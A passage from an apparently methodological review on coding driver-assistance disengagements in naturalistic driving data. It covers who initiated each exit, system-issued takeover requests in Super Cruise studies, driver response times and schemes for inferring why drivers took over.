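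Mixing the rules is worse than choosing either one. Nordhoff and De Winter's table classifies sudden unexplained braking by the car as system-initiated but erratic steering by the car as driver-initiated, although the driver wanted neither. Yang and colleagues list the same kind of braking among the things that lead drivers to disengage. Combining counts from the two papers would group different kinds of event under one name.

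### When the record shows no driver input

One of Wang and Zhou's analyses gives a sense of how often the evidence is not enough to tell whether the driver or the system ended assistance. It covers 1,887 episodes in which a car with assistance on was closing on the vehicle ahead and the driver had made no input for three seconds before the closing began. Assistance ended within three seconds after the closing began in 308 episodes, which Wang and Zhou sorted by the input they found.

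The driver braked first in 209 cases, pressed the accelerator first in 15, and steered without using either pedal in 18. In another 54, the only input came more than two seconds before assistance ended. In the remaining 12, the signals show no input from ten seconds before the disengagement to two seconds after it.

Those 12 may not all be system exits, because a press of the cancel button would look the same, as Wang and Zhou's description of button cancellations implies. A driver who cancels behind slower traffic may not need a pedal for the next two seconds, especially in an electric car that slows by itself when nobody presses the accelerator. The steering threshold could also have hidden a small wheel movement. In some cars the relevant signal may be missing or mean something different, since Wang and Zhou note that signal availability and meaning vary with the vehicle and recording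 setup.

The other 296 cases were not necessarily driver-initiated either. The five groups add up to 308, so a case in which the driver first braked a second after the switch-off must be among the 209, and that driver could have been reacting to a system exit. The 209 would also include a driver who braked because of an alert, because the groups depend only on driver inputs. The number of system exits could therefore be higher or lower than 12. That figure also comes from a narrow sample of cars approaching other cars, so it provides little information about drop-outs on an empty road where the lane lines disappear.

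### What the "undetermined" label saves

In 66 of the 308 disengagements (the 54 and the 12 together), the signals show no driver input within two seconds of the switch-off. The table shows the results of four ways of handling these 66 events, as a test of what happens without an "undetermined" label. It provisionally treats the other 242 as driver-initiated.

| Treatment of the 66 events | Driver | System | Undetermined | System share |
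|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label all of them "driver" | 308 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Label only the 12 without any input "system" | 296 | 12 | 0 | 3.9% |
| Label all of them "system" | 242 | 66 | 0 | 21.4% |
| Label all of them "undetermined" | 242 | 0 | 66 | 0% to 21.4% |

Without the extra label, the estimated share of system exits is 0, 3.9 or 21.4 percent, depending on a choice that a paper may not mention. The label shows readers that the recordings do not narrow this range. The range could be wider if some of the 242 were reactions to system exits.

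Labelling errors matter more when system exits are rare. Consumer Watchdog's *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say* reports second-hand that the car initiated 0.5 percent of nearly 20,000 Autopilot disengagements in an MIT study, which would be about 100 events. If a coder found all 100 but also mislabelled 1 percent of the other 19,900 as system exits, the system category would contain 299 events, and two-thirds of them would be mistakes. Mislabelling 30 real system exits as driver exits would increase the driver category by less than 0.2 percent but reduce the count of system exits by 30 percent.

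These errors also affect studies that don't report a share. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* uses 290 human-initiated disengagements to model where drivers look when nothing critical is happening. If a system exit were misclassified as human-initiated, the model would treat a driver's downward glance at a chime as ordinary behaviour. Leaving undetermined events out of such a sample is sensible, because the researchers need clearly human-initiated examples more than a complete count.

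For a count or a rate, however, leaving out undetermined events can itself introduce bias. If most of the 66 were drivers calmly pressing cancel, dropping them would overstate how often drivers braked, raising the share of takeovers led by braking from 68 percent of 308 to 86 percent of 242. The share of undetermined events may also vary by make, because some cars record the cancel button and others don't. Researchers should therefore report the number of undetermined events for each car model and calculate any comparison twice, once counting all of these events as driver-initiated and once counting them all as system-initiated.

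A short test of each vehicle model can shrink the undetermined group. On a closed road, a driver can end assistance in separate trials by braking lightly, turning the wheel, pressing cancel and accelerating, while a camera films the controls and the instrument cluster. The recordings show which signals each action changes and how late the status signal arrives. If pressing cancel leaves no trace in the signals, the team knows before the study begins that it needs a camera on the driver's hands.

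## Coding the exits that the system starts, and how drivers respond

Annotators need to record what prompted each system-initiated disengagement and what the driver did next, because these disengagements can make very different demands on the driver. A driver reaching the end of the roads that the system covers has probably seen the junction well in advance, but when a radar fails, the alert is the first sign of trouble.

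Much of the evidence on both points comes from Super Cruise, GM's Level 2 system for mapped roads. It lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while a camera checks that they are facing the road. A light bar on the wheel flashes green as a reminder to pay attention and red when the driver must take over steering. The car logs its changes of state, so researchers can find takeover requests without inferring them from the driver's inputs.

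### Five prompts to code

| Prompt | What to look for | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the design domain | Map position, an exit ramp, the start of roadworks | Lost lane markings, where roadworks have removed the lines |
| Lost lane markings or sensing | Lines fading on the road video, glare, heavy rain | A system fault, such as ice on the radar |
| System fault | A fault message on the instrument cluster | A brief loss of sensing |
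| Driver inattention | Earlier reminders, the driver's eyes on the cabin video | A sensor that fails to detect an attentive driver |
| Driver act beyond the system's limits | Accelerator and speed signals before the request | A driver-initiated exit |

Some events fit two rows. For example, when lane lines disappear among roadworks cones, the car has left its operating domain and its camera has lost the lines. If the cause is given in the alert, the annotator should code that cause. Otherwise, it seems best to code the condition that appeared closest in time to the takeover request and add the other as a note.

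Driver inattention is the easiest prompt to code wrongly, because the car detects it only indirectly. Russell and colleagues sampled 449 "requests to intervene" in their naturalistic study, and in 331 of them (74 percent) the driver had at least one hand on the wheel when the alert began. Most of their cars used steering input to detect hands on the wheel, so a light grip could trigger a request. The alert alone is poor evidence of inattention, and the annotator needs the cabin video.

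Nordhoff's interviews with Tesla users support keeping this prompt separate from the others. Of the thirty-five subcategories, seven concern things in the environment that the automation could not handle, and three concern how the automation perceived the driver. A better road-facing camera might reduce the environmental problems but would do little to change how the automation perceives the driver.

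### What prompted 137,548 requests

The largest count by cause comes from *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues at the University of Michigan and GM, which makes the system. The team received data over the air from 2,642 Cadillac CT6 sedans of model years 2018 and 2019. Over 14 months, owners drove 1.7 million miles with Super Cruise on, and the cars issued a takeover request every 8.8 minutes of that driving. The team sorted by cause the 137,548 requests that occurred on motorways and had good location data, and modelled how long each kind lasted, from the request until the car detected that the driver was steering.

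| Cause of the request | Share | Average duration | Who acted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| System limit, such as lost lane lines or an unmapped road | 58% | 2.77 s | System |
| Followed an attention reminder | 24% | 2.66 s | System |
| Occurred while the driver was overriding the steering, for example onto an exit ramp | 12% | 1.73 s | System |
| Driver ended assistance, for example by braking, without taking the steering | 4% | 1.75 s | Driver |
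| System fault | 2% | 2.72 s | System |

The last column applies the rule from the previous section and is not part of the GM analysis. It shows why an annotator can't label every request system-initiated. In the 4 percent row, about 5,500 events, the driver braked first, and the car then issued the request because the driver had not taken the wheel. These events are driver-initiated, and the request only reminds the driver to finish taking over.

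The 12 percent row is harder to classify. Steering overrides Super Cruise without ending assistance, so the request is the first act that can end it, and the rule codes the event as "system". But many of these drivers were leaving the motorway on purpose. A driver who took the same exit in a Tesla by turning the wheel would end assistance directly, and the event would be driver-initiated. Comparisons of the two systems should exclude planned exits, or they will mostly reflect this difference in design.

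The 58 percent row combines two of the five prompts, one for leaving the domain and one for losing the lane lines. GM could reduce the first kind of request by mapping more roads, but reducing the second would take better sensing. The cars sent no video, so an analyst can't check which requests followed faded lines.

Requests in the two groups where the driver had already acted were about a second shorter than the other requests. LeBlanc and colleagues suggest that these drivers anticipated the request. The researchers warn against relying on the exact durations, because the cars reported their state only once a second and every request lasts at least one second by design. A one-second gap between large groups is much less likely to be an artifact of the recording.

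Drivers resolved 91 percent of attention reminders before the system escalated to a request. The paper's abstract gives 57 percent as the share of engagements with reminders, but the body gives 47 percent and uses 57 percent for the share that included a steering override. The abstract's figure is probably wrong, since a later study by the same team found reminders in 49 percent of engagements.

### The MIT study of system-initiated exits

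In *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving* (2023), Gershon, Mehler and Reimer recorded where drivers were looking and what their hands were doing, which fleet data can't show. Fourteen drivers from the Boston area each had a 2018 Cadillac CT6 for a month, after half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. Four cameras filmed the driver's face, the cabin, the instrument cluster and the road ahead.

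The team defined an automation-initiated disengagement as an event in which Super Cruise issued an immediate disengagement request. *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, the conference version of the study, uses the term "immediate takeover request". Both versions list three kinds of trigger: a change in the design domain, such as entering a construction zone; a driver action, such as accelerating beyond the braking authority of the ACC; and a failure of sensing, computation or planning. A filter flagged candidates in the CAN data, and trained coders watched the ten seconds before and after each one to confirm the event and note the surroundings.

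By this definition, the event begins with the request, while the steering assistance is still working. Super Cruise keeps the car centered in its lane until the driver actively steers, and the logged state changes only then. A researcher who aligns events by that change would therefore place time zero about two seconds later than Gershon and colleagues do.

The drivers covered 5,514 miles with Super Cruise on, and the team confirmed 265 events. Each driver had between 0 and 52 events, with a mean of 18.9, so one driver accounted for about a fifth of the total. At the GM fleet's average speed, a request every 8.8 minutes is about one every 10 miles, roughly twice as often as in the MIT cars. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap, because inattention is not on the MIT list of triggers and GM's count includes requests that followed a driver's own action.

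Three-quarters of the events happened in daylight and 91 percent on dry roads. Drivers may have done most of their assisted driving in those conditions, so these figures don't show that Super Cruise performs worse in them. Only 3 percent of the events occurred on ramps and 3.4 percent in construction zones or tunnels. The recorded road features therefore explain few of the exits, and a coder would need the alert message or the lane-line data to find a reason for the others.

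For the analysis of behavior, the team kept the 187 events in which the driver's eyes and hands were visible and Super Cruise had been on for at least ten seconds. This removed 29 percent of the events, including any in which the system disengaged soon after the driver switched it on. Drivers may still have had their hands on the wheel during those early disengagements, so the remaining sample could overstate how often drivers have their hands off the wheel when the system issues a takeover request.

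### Why 265 events and 1 percent can both be right

In 89 percent of the 187 events, Super Cruise ended but ACC went on controlling speed. In the other 11 percent, the car went straight to manual driving. An earlier paper from the same group, *Driver behavior and the use of automation in real-world driving* (Gershon, Seaman and colleagues, 2021), calls system-initiated exits from Super Cruise to manual driving rare, at 1 percent. That figure excludes exits to ACC, which helps explain why it is so low despite the 265 system-initiated events among fourteen drivers.

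Eleven percent of 187 is about 21 events. If the same share held for all 265, about 29 went straight to manual and about 236 dropped to ACC, so a researcher who counted only the events that went straight to manual would miss roughly eight of every nine.

A rough check suggests that this accounts for most of the gap, though perhaps not all. The average Super Cruise engagement in GM's fleet covered 5.7 miles. At that length, 5,514 miles would contain about 970 engagements, each with one exit. The 29 exits to manual would be 3 percent of those exits, and all 265 events would be 27 percent. For the 29 to be 1 percent, the drivers would have had to make about 2,900 exits, or one every two miles. They may have used the system in shorter stretches than GM's customers did, or the 1 percent may be a share of a larger set of transitions, such as one including changes between ACC and manual driving.

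A count of system-initiated disengagements should include both kinds of exit, since the driver has to start steering in either case. The either-signal rule used for ADAS-TO would detect only the 11 percent.

### How quickly drivers take over

Before the request, drivers in the MIT study had both hands off the wheel 78 percent of the time and both hands on it 3 percent. The team used an algorithm to find the points at which the trend in hands-free driving changed. Hands-free driving stayed at its earlier level for the first 0.6 seconds after the request, then fell steeply for 0.9 seconds. From 1.5 seconds onward, most drivers had at least one hand on the wheel.

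Gershon and colleagues measured takeover time up to the moment when the car registered active steering, so touching the wheel did not by itself count as taking over. Takeover time averaged 2.4 seconds for drivers who were hands-free at the takeover request and 1.8 seconds for those with at least one hand on the wheel. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.026) in a model that allows for differences between drivers. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 18 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds, but the car was still steering itself over that distance. The same delay would be more serious in a car whose steering assistance drops out without a request.

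Russell and colleagues measured the time to an earlier point, the driver's first reaction, which could be a glance at the instrument panel, a hand moving toward the wheel or a foot moving to the brake. They then measured the time until a hand was on the wheel. They included only the 118 requests made when the driver had no hands on the wheel, and followed each one for five seconds.

| Study | The clock stops when | Drivers | Mean time |
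|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | The driver first reacts | Hands off, reacted within 5 s (95 events) | 0.94 s |
| Russell and colleagues | A hand reaches the wheel | Hands off, did so within 5 s (83 events) | 1.79 s |
| Gershon and colleagues | The car registers steering | At least one hand on | 1.8 s |
| Gershon and colleagues | The car registers steering | Hands off | 2.4 s |
| LeBlanc and colleagues | The car registers steering | All requests from a system limit | 2.77 s |

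Of the two values near 1.8 seconds, one is the time hands-free drivers took to touch the wheel and the other is the time drivers already touching it took to steer, so their similarity does not show agreement.

Leaving out the slow responses also lowers Russell and colleagues' averages. In 35 of the 118 events, the driver did not put a hand back on the wheel within five seconds. If all 35 had done so at exactly five seconds, the mean would be 2.7 seconds instead of 1.79, so the true mean must be higher than 2.7. An annotator should record such an event as "no response within five seconds" and keep it in the data, since statistical methods for durations can use a minimum value.

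The quickest reaction in the study came 0.03 seconds after the request, so the driver must have begun reacting before the request. Some of the cars gave an earlier prompt, and for those the coders checked whether the driver had already reacted to it. If so, the reaction time should be measured from the prompt.

### Where drivers look

After a request in the MIT study, drivers put their hands back on the wheel much sooner than their glances returned to their earlier pattern. In the ten seconds before the request, 80 percent of glances were on the road and 6 percent on the instrument cluster. In the ten seconds after, 69 percent were on the road and 24 percent on the cluster. Glances at the center stack or down toward the lap, where a phone might be, fell from 8 to 3 percent, which suggests that drivers put other tasks aside.

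The share of glances on the road began to fall 0.3 seconds after the request and did not start to recover until 6.1 seconds after it. The share was still below its earlier level when the coding stopped at ten seconds, so the time to full recovery is unknown. The 85th percentile of road glance length, which only 15 percent of glances exceed, fell from 6.63 to 1.77 seconds. Gershon and colleagues think drivers were looking for an explanation of the request or for the state of the system. If so, a clearer display might shorten the search, although the study did not test other displays.

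The way the team divided glances into those before and after the request may have affected one of the results. The conference version reports 262 moves from road to cluster before the request but only 156 back, and 412 moves to the cluster after it but 503 back. Drivers almost always looked back at the road after the cluster, so the two counts should be close in each period, as they are for both periods combined (674 and 659). The most likely explanation is that the analysis assigned each move to the period in which the earlier glance began. If a driver was watching the road when the light bar turned red and then looked down, that move would count as happening before the request. Around a hundred moves may have been assigned to the wrong period this way, which would make the published 57 percent rise in looks from the road to the cluster too small. Coders can avoid the problem by timing each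 move from the moment the eyes leave the first location.

### When the driver does not respond

Some drivers ignore a request deliberately. Russell and colleagues describe six events in which a hands-free driver either showed no reaction or did not touch the wheel within five seconds. All six happened in the driver's first week, in clear daytime weather and free or stable traffic, while the driver was looking ahead with hands in the lap or hovering near the wheel. Drivers in such events were often explaining the system to a passenger. Russell and colleagues infer that the drivers were testing the system, which seems right for these six. The other 29 events without a hand on the wheel may have had other causes.

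Drivers' tests of the system also distorted a trend over time. Drivers appeared to return their hands to the wheel about 10 percent faster over the course of the study, but the change was no longer significant when the team removed four first-week events in which the driver kept their hands off on purpose. If annotators mark apparent tests, later analysts can run the comparison with and without them.

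If a Super Cruise driver doesn't respond to a request, the car moves to a further warning stage, locks the driver out of the system until the next ignition cycle, and eventually stops in its lane. LeBlanc and colleagues found six such stops. In four, the car had been travelling below 14 mph in the minute before, probably in stop-and-go traffic, and in the other two it had been going faster than 60 mph. Every car then drove on for at least three miles. The initiator is "system" in all six cases, but without video the reason for the missing response has to stay undetermined, because the driver may have been asleep, curious about what the car would do, or steering too gently for the car to detect.

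### Braking after a request

Drivers seldom respond first by braking; only 2 of the 118 hands-free drivers in Russell and colleagues' sample did. Cars may still slow down sharply. LeBlanc and colleagues examined peak deceleration in the five seconds after Super Cruise disengaged. They compared each event with trips the same car made in manual or ACC driving, over the same stretch of road at about the same time of day, and placed a "phantom" disengagement at the same spot in each of those trips.

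Drivers often end assistance because they need to slow down anyway. To allow for this, the team divided the odds ratio at each braking threshold by the ratio at 1 metre per second squared. If hard braking had been no more overrepresented than moderate braking, the resulting ratios would all be about 1. After requests that involved neither a motorway exit nor an attention warning, they were 1.22 at a threshold of 1.5 metres per second squared, 1.56 at 2.0 and 2.21 at 2.6. Hard braking was more common after these requests than drivers' general tendency to slow down would explain. The records combine the driver's braking with the car's, so it is unclear whether drivers were startled, the traffic was already difficult, or the ACC was braking.

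Requests that followed an attention warning showed the opposite pattern. The figure was 10.13 at the gentlest threshold, 0.5 metres per second squared, and below 1 at every threshold from 1.5 upward. Super Cruise eases off the throttle to alert an inattentive driver, so the car slows a little whatever the driver does. Coders should therefore record driver braking from the brake-pedal signal rather than from a fall in speed.

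### Newer hands-free cars

In *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, the same team, LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, repeated the work on 5,829 cars of model year 2021. Over ten months and 2.8 million miles driven with the system engaged, the cars issued 248,883 takeover requests. About 5,200 of these (2.1 percent) led to the next warning stage, and 19 ended with the car stopped in its lane, always after a request at less than 45 mph. The team gives no breakdown by cause to compare with the earlier one.

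The 2021 cars could change lanes at the driver's request, and drivers used this feature more than they changed lanes by hand. The cars could also use Super Cruise on divided roads with junctions at ground level. The lane-change feature probably reduces the number of requests that arise during a steering override, while the added roads may include more places where the system reaches a limit. The mixture of prompts could therefore differ even if the total is similar. GM and the university have scheduled a third study, with 10,000 cars of model year 2025 that also work on undivided roads and change lanes automatically. Until its results appear, the published shares by cause describe cars from 2018 and 2019.

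## Coding the driver's reason from video and vehicle signals

After coding a disengagement as driver-initiated, the annotator has to infer and code the driver's reason. Researchers working from recordings alone have sorted takeovers by the driver's purpose, by what the driver was doing around the time the system was switched off, by the visible scene, and by how the car moved afterwards. Only sorting by purpose tries to identify the reason itself, and it requires the most inference.

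### Sorting by purpose

In a 2021 study of real-world automation use, Gershon, Seaman and colleagues sort takeovers into strategic, manoeuvre and control takeovers, following the psychologist John Michon's three levels of driving. At the strategic level, the driver chooses the route, so ending assistance to leave the motorway is a strategic takeover. At the manoeuvre level, the driver deals with the road and traffic over the next few seconds, for example by merging, so ending assistance to pass a slower car is a manoeuvre takeover. At the control level, the driver makes small, almost automatic corrections to speed and steering, so ending assistance to adjust the car's speed or lane position is a control takeover.

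Drivers in that study made roughly ten transitions per trip, and the three kinds of takeover differed in vehicle motion and duration. These differences suggest that the categories reflect distinct behaviour, but they are less useful for classifying a single event, because groups with different averages can still overlap widely.

The annotator sees whether the car left the road or changed lanes and, if it did, infers that the driver took over for that purpose. That inference is safe when a lane change comes two seconds after the switch-off and weaker when an exit comes forty seconds after it. It also depends on how common route changes are. Dalgaard (2021), in *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation*, reports that Gershon had expected takeovers mainly when drivers left the highway, and that the results were surprising. Yang and colleagues similarly found that drivers took an exit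 or turned onto a smaller road within a minute in 276 (42 percent) of the 664 takeovers that had the necessary location data.

Michon's levels are also nested. A driver who leaves the motorway does so by changing lanes, and changes lanes by steering and braking, so an annotator could defend any of the three labels. One workable rule is to code the highest level that the recording supports, which makes every exit strategic. But a takeover shortly before an exit is then coded as strategic even if the driver was reacting to something else.

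Labeling the driver's purpose doesn't show whether the system could have performed the maneuver. *Characterizing the use of Tesla's Auto Lane Change Feature in Driver-Initiated Maneuvers* (2022) covers 5,154 manual and automated lane changes by 19 drivers in over 691 hours of driving. The drivers changed lanes by hand more often than with the automatic feature, even though they used Autopilot more than they drove manually. Some presumably preferred to change lanes themselves, so an annotator can't infer from a manual lane change that the system was unable to do it.

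### Recording what the driver was doing

A camera facing the driver gives evidence that road video lacks. Yang and colleagues list *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020) among studies that compare where drivers looked and how they controlled the steering wheel before and after a transfer of control. The sample in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* includes only non-critical disengagements on highways.

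Here the annotator infers from the driver's gaze and hand position that nothing critical was happening. This rules out an emergency but puts planned exits, lane changes and mild irritation with the system in one group. That suits a study of attention, which needs ordinary handbacks as a reference, but finding out what to improve in the system requires finer categories.

Glances can help divide the group. If a driver checks the mirror on the exit side and then brakes, a planned exit becomes more likely. If the driver looks down at the instrument cluster and then presses cancel, the system's behaviour or a message may have prompted the takeover. A glance at the vehicle ahead is weaker evidence, because drivers in the MIT study of system-initiated disengagements looked at the road most of the time.

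### Sorting by the visible scene

ADAS-TO's labels require the least inference, because they describe what the car did in the video. Wang and Zhou label a clip a turn if the car turns at an intersection or leaves the through road. They label it a traffic-control stop if the car stops or clearly slows for a red light, stop sign or similar control. Turns, traffic-control stops and lane changes make up 60 percent of the clips.

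Some of the takeovers in the 60 percent were related to the system's abilities, since Wang and Zhou describe the stops as beyond what the assistance can do. A driver who brakes for a red light had planned to stop but also had to, because the car would not have stopped for the light. The same is probably true of most turns at intersections. Turns and traffic-control stops make up 44 percent of the dataset, and an analyst could code the same clips as either system limits or planned manoeuvres. A paper that reports a share of "system limits" therefore has to state how it coded stops at red lights.

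The label for clips of continued lane keeping or car following records only that no manoeuvre was visible, so it groups drivers who braked for a car cutting in with drivers who were tired of the system's speed. Deciding which clips belong in this group also takes judgement, and when the team relabelled a sample blind, about one label in five changed.

Wang and Zhou screened takeovers for signs of more serious cases, such as hard braking, a sharp turn of the wheel or a large drift from the lane center. Reviewers labelled the surroundings of 749 of these cases, and a case could have more than one label.

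| Context on the video and in the signals | Cases | Share of 749 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing rapidly on the vehicle ahead | 323 | 43.1% |
| Sharp curve | 122 | 16.3% |
| Large or very close vehicle nearby | 107 | 14.3% |
| Sudden cut-in | 82 | 10.9% |
| Merge, split or change in lane lines | 69 | 9.2% |
| Faint lane lines | 58 | 7.7% |
| Oncoming traffic | 29 | 3.9% |
| Car swaying in its lane | 20 | 2.7% |
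| Warning sign or similar | 16 | 2.1% |
| Bump or road disturbance | 14 | 1.9% |
| Other | 30 | 4.0% |

These labels come much closer to a reason. A driver who takes over as a car cuts in was very likely responding to it. A large vehicle nearby is harder to interpret because drivers routinely pass lorries without ending assistance, so an annotator who calls it the reason has to assume that it bothered this driver. The shares also depend on the screening, which may have excluded events where a car cut in and the driver lifted off gently. The table therefore can't show how often cut-ins prompt takeovers in general.

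### Sorting by how the car moved afterwards

Yang and colleagues used a program to form groups from their 739 takeovers. For each takeover, they measured the car's speed when the system switched off and, over the next ten seconds, its change in speed, hardest acceleration and braking, and largest steering angles. They also measured steering speed for the Cadillacs and sideways acceleration for the Teslas. They then rescaled the measures so that none would dominate.

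The method is called hierarchical clustering. Each takeover starts in its own group. At each step the program merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups, until only one group is left. If three takeovers differ only in how much speed the car lost, and the losses are 2, 4 and 20 mph, merging the first two adds 2 to the sum of squared distances from the group average. Merging the 4 and the 20 adds 128, so the program joins the 2 and the 4. The mergers form a tree, which researchers cut to get the final groups. Yang and colleagues chose the cuts by eye, dividing the Super Cruise tree into four groups and the Autopilot tree into five, and then named the groups.

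| Type | Super Cruise takeovers | Mean speed | Exit within a minute | Autopilot takeovers | Mean speed | Exit within a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 143 | 62.8 mph | 40.8% | 324 | 63.3 mph | 39.8% |
| Braking | 52 | 57.5 mph | 42.3% | 119 | 51.5 mph | 50.4% |
| Accelerating | 12 | 24.4 mph | 33.3% | 42 | 25.9 mph | 42.9% |
| Evasive | 7 | 12.4 mph | 14.3% | 25 | 18.1 mph | 44.0% |
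| Right-swerve | 0 | – | – | 14 | 13.9 mph | 21.4% |

The Autopilot groups add up to 524, one fewer than the 525 events that Yang and colleagues describe. Two Cadillac drivers had no location data, so the Super Cruise exit shares come from 140 takeovers. An "exit" here means the car spent at least four seconds on a connecting road or a smaller road within the minute after the takeover, so it can include a link from one motorway to another. The search for an exit stopped if the driver switched assistance back on.

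Yang and colleagues associate braking takeovers with upcoming exits. The timing supports this, since exits that followed braking takeovers came on average 14.5 seconds later in the Cadillacs and 15 seconds later in the Teslas, compared with 30 and 22 seconds for normal takeovers. The share of takeovers followed by an exit supports it much less. In the Cadillacs, exits followed braking takeovers hardly more often than normal ones (11 of 26 against 40 of 98). The ten-point difference in the Teslas would barely reach statistical significance even if every takeover had come from a different driver. Hard braking may thus be some indication of how near an exit is, but little indication of whether there is one.

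When no exit followed a braking takeover, slow traffic is the more likely explanation. Yang and colleagues measured the car's lowest speed between 10 and 60 seconds after the takeover. It averaged 18 mph in the Cadillacs and 22 mph in the Teslas after braking takeovers, compared with about 43 mph in both after normal takeovers. Many of the drivers who braked were apparently slowing for something further down the road.

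The names of the smaller groups imply more than was measured. "Evasive" implies a hazard, but no measurement used in the clustering describes one. The Cadillac version of this group has seven takeovers by three drivers, who turned the wheel about 10 degrees each way. In the Tesla version, drivers turned the wheel 39 degrees to the left and braked only half as hard. In the right-swerve group, drivers turned the wheel 60 degrees to the right at 14 mph, which also fits an ordinary right turn at a junction. Yang and colleagues suggest that Super Cruise has no such group because it works only on mapped highways, but that explanation fits turns at least as well as swerves. Wang and Zhou's reviewers, working from video, would probably have classified many of these events as turns.

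Yang and colleagues explain the takeovers in the accelerating group as responses to an unwanted action by the system. Super Cruise had slowed the car by an average of 11.5 mph before these takeovers, compared with 3.1 mph before normal ones, and the driver then accelerated hard. The driver may well have found the slowing excessive, but the traffic ahead may also have started to move and the driver followed it sooner than the system did.

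### One braking event under four schemes

For example, a driver is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) on a motorway with steering assistance and ACC on. A lorry 40 metres ahead is travelling at 25 metres per second and slowing. The driver brakes, which ends assistance, and slows by 17 mph over the next few seconds. Fifteen seconds after assistance ends, the car moves into an exit lane.

| Scheme | What the annotator observes | What the annotator infers | Label |
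|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, after Michon (Gershon, Seaman and colleagues) | Braking, a slowing lorry, an exit 15 s later | Which of the two the driver was acting on | Strategic if the exit, control if the lorry |
| Driver behaviour (Morando and colleagues) | The driver's eyes and hands, and who acted first | That the situation was not critical | Driver-initiated, probably non-critical |
| Visible scene (Wang and Zhou) | Ten seconds on either side, with the car still behind the lorry at the end | That the driver planned no manoeuvre | Continued lane keeping or car following |
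| Motion afterwards (Yang and colleagues) | A loss of 17 mph from motorway speed | That the event resembles others in its group | Braking, with an exit within a minute |

An annotator can defend each of these labels, but the scene label is misleading because the ADAS-TO clip ends five seconds before the exit. If the driver had braked nine seconds before the exit instead of fifteen, the reviewers would have seen the car leave its lane and labelled the clip a lane change, even though the driver's reason would have been the same.

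The motion label changes with the driver's style. Teslas in the braking group slowed by 17.3 mph on average, so this event fits that group well. A driver who saw the lorry earlier and slowed by only 4 mph would be in the normal group, even though the reason for the takeover was the same. The groups also have no fixed boundaries, so researchers with new data must either match each takeover to the nearest published group or run the clustering again, which may give different groups.

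With the purpose label, the annotator has to choose one reason, but this takeover seems to have had two. The driver would have ended assistance for the exit within fifteen seconds anyway, so the exit explains why there was a takeover. The lorry probably explains the takeover's timing and the amount of braking. It therefore seems better to give the reason code two fields, one for why assistance had to end and one for why it ended at that moment. Here the codes would be "planned exit" and "slowing vehicle ahead". When the annotator can support only one, the other field should be coded "unknown".

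Using two fields also keeps the event from distorting later comparisons. An analyst studying how well ACC handles slowing traffic would include this takeover, while one counting takeovers that a better system could have prevented would exclude it. With a single "strategic" label, both would exclude it.

### Why discomfort is hard to see

The same recording fits a driver who had not yet thought about the exit but disliked how quickly the car was closing on the lorry. It also fits a driver who felt fine but had a nervous passenger. Discomfort may leave no trace except the takeover that the annotator is trying to explain. If annotators label a takeover "discomfort" because they can see no other reason, they are only renaming the unexplained group. They can later find a missed exit on a map, but they cannot find missed discomfort by rechecking the recording.

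Wang and Zhou's analysis of approaches to slower vehicles suggests one way to get some indirect evidence. They use a measure called looming, the closing speed divided by the gap, which is the inverse of time-to-collision. For the lorry it is 5 divided by 40, or 0.125 per second. From 822 takeovers in which the driver kept following the same vehicle, they estimated how hard drivers brake at a given looming, speed and gap:

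braking = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^−0.22 × looming

Speed is in metres per second, the gap in metres and braking in metres per second squared. The fitted rule also includes a delay of about a third of a second, which can be ignored here. For the lorry, the rule gives braking of about 2.2 metres per second squared. If the ACC was braking at 0.5 when the driver stepped in, a typical driver in the data would have braked much harder, so the annotator has some reason to think the approach felt too fast.

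Wang and Zhou turn this into a score for the seconds before a takeover. They start the model from the car's actual state one second earlier and let it drive for that second behind the same vehicle. "Excess looming" is the amount by which the assisted car's actual looming exceeds the model's. For each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming, the odds that assistance would end in the next quarter of a second were about 20 percent higher, after allowing for speed, the current looming and other factors. The association held when the team left out the five drivers who had contributed most.

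Excess looming is too weak to label single events. Adding it to Wang and Zhou's model raised the model's score for ranking moments when assistance was about to end above moments when it was not from 0.756 to 0.765, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The reference for calculating the excess also comes from people who had just decided to take over and may have been braking harder than they would in ordinary traffic. Wang and Zhou caution that it does not measure what a particular driver expected. An annotator could record excess looming beside the reason code but should not use it to choose the code.

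### Why system limits are hard to see

Although a system limit is a fact about the car rather than a feeling, it is difficult to code because a driver who takes over in time prevents the limit from showing. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that they can't tell from their data how a conflict would have developed had the assistance stayed on.

In one recorded example, a factory system hardly changed speed for much of its approach to a slower vehicle. It began to slow late, and then the driver braked sharply. Two standard car-following models, given the same data on the vehicle ahead, started slowing earlier. This is good evidence that the system slowed late compared with the models, but it doesn't settle whether the system would have stopped in time or whether the driver took over because of the delay.

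The video and the signals sometimes disagree. In 97 of the 323 cases of rapid closing, reviewers could plainly see a vehicle ahead, but the logged data omitted it, included it late or did not match it. Wang and Zhou don't code these cases as failures to detect a vehicle, because the recordings don't show whether a sensor, the tracking software or the carmaker's controller was responsible. When a factory system was driving, the data also don't show which vehicle it chose to follow, so it may have been tracking one that the log missed.

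A reviewer can't tell from the video alone whether the car could read the lane lines. The lines were hard to see on the video in 58 of the 749 reviewed cases, but the car's factory camera, which has its own software, could have read them without trouble. The confidence values recorded with the clips don't show this either, because they come from the recording software. The car can also misread lines that look clear to a reviewer.

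An annotator should code "system limit" only on positive evidence. This could be an alert that gives the limit as its cause, a steering command that drops to zero as the lane lines fade, or a condition that the owner's manual excludes, such as a red light for a system that does not respond to lights. Faint lane lines or a close lorry alone justify only "possible system limit". This rule will undercount limits that drivers anticipated and handled early, which will be more common in careful drivers' recordings.

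## Asking drivers why they took over

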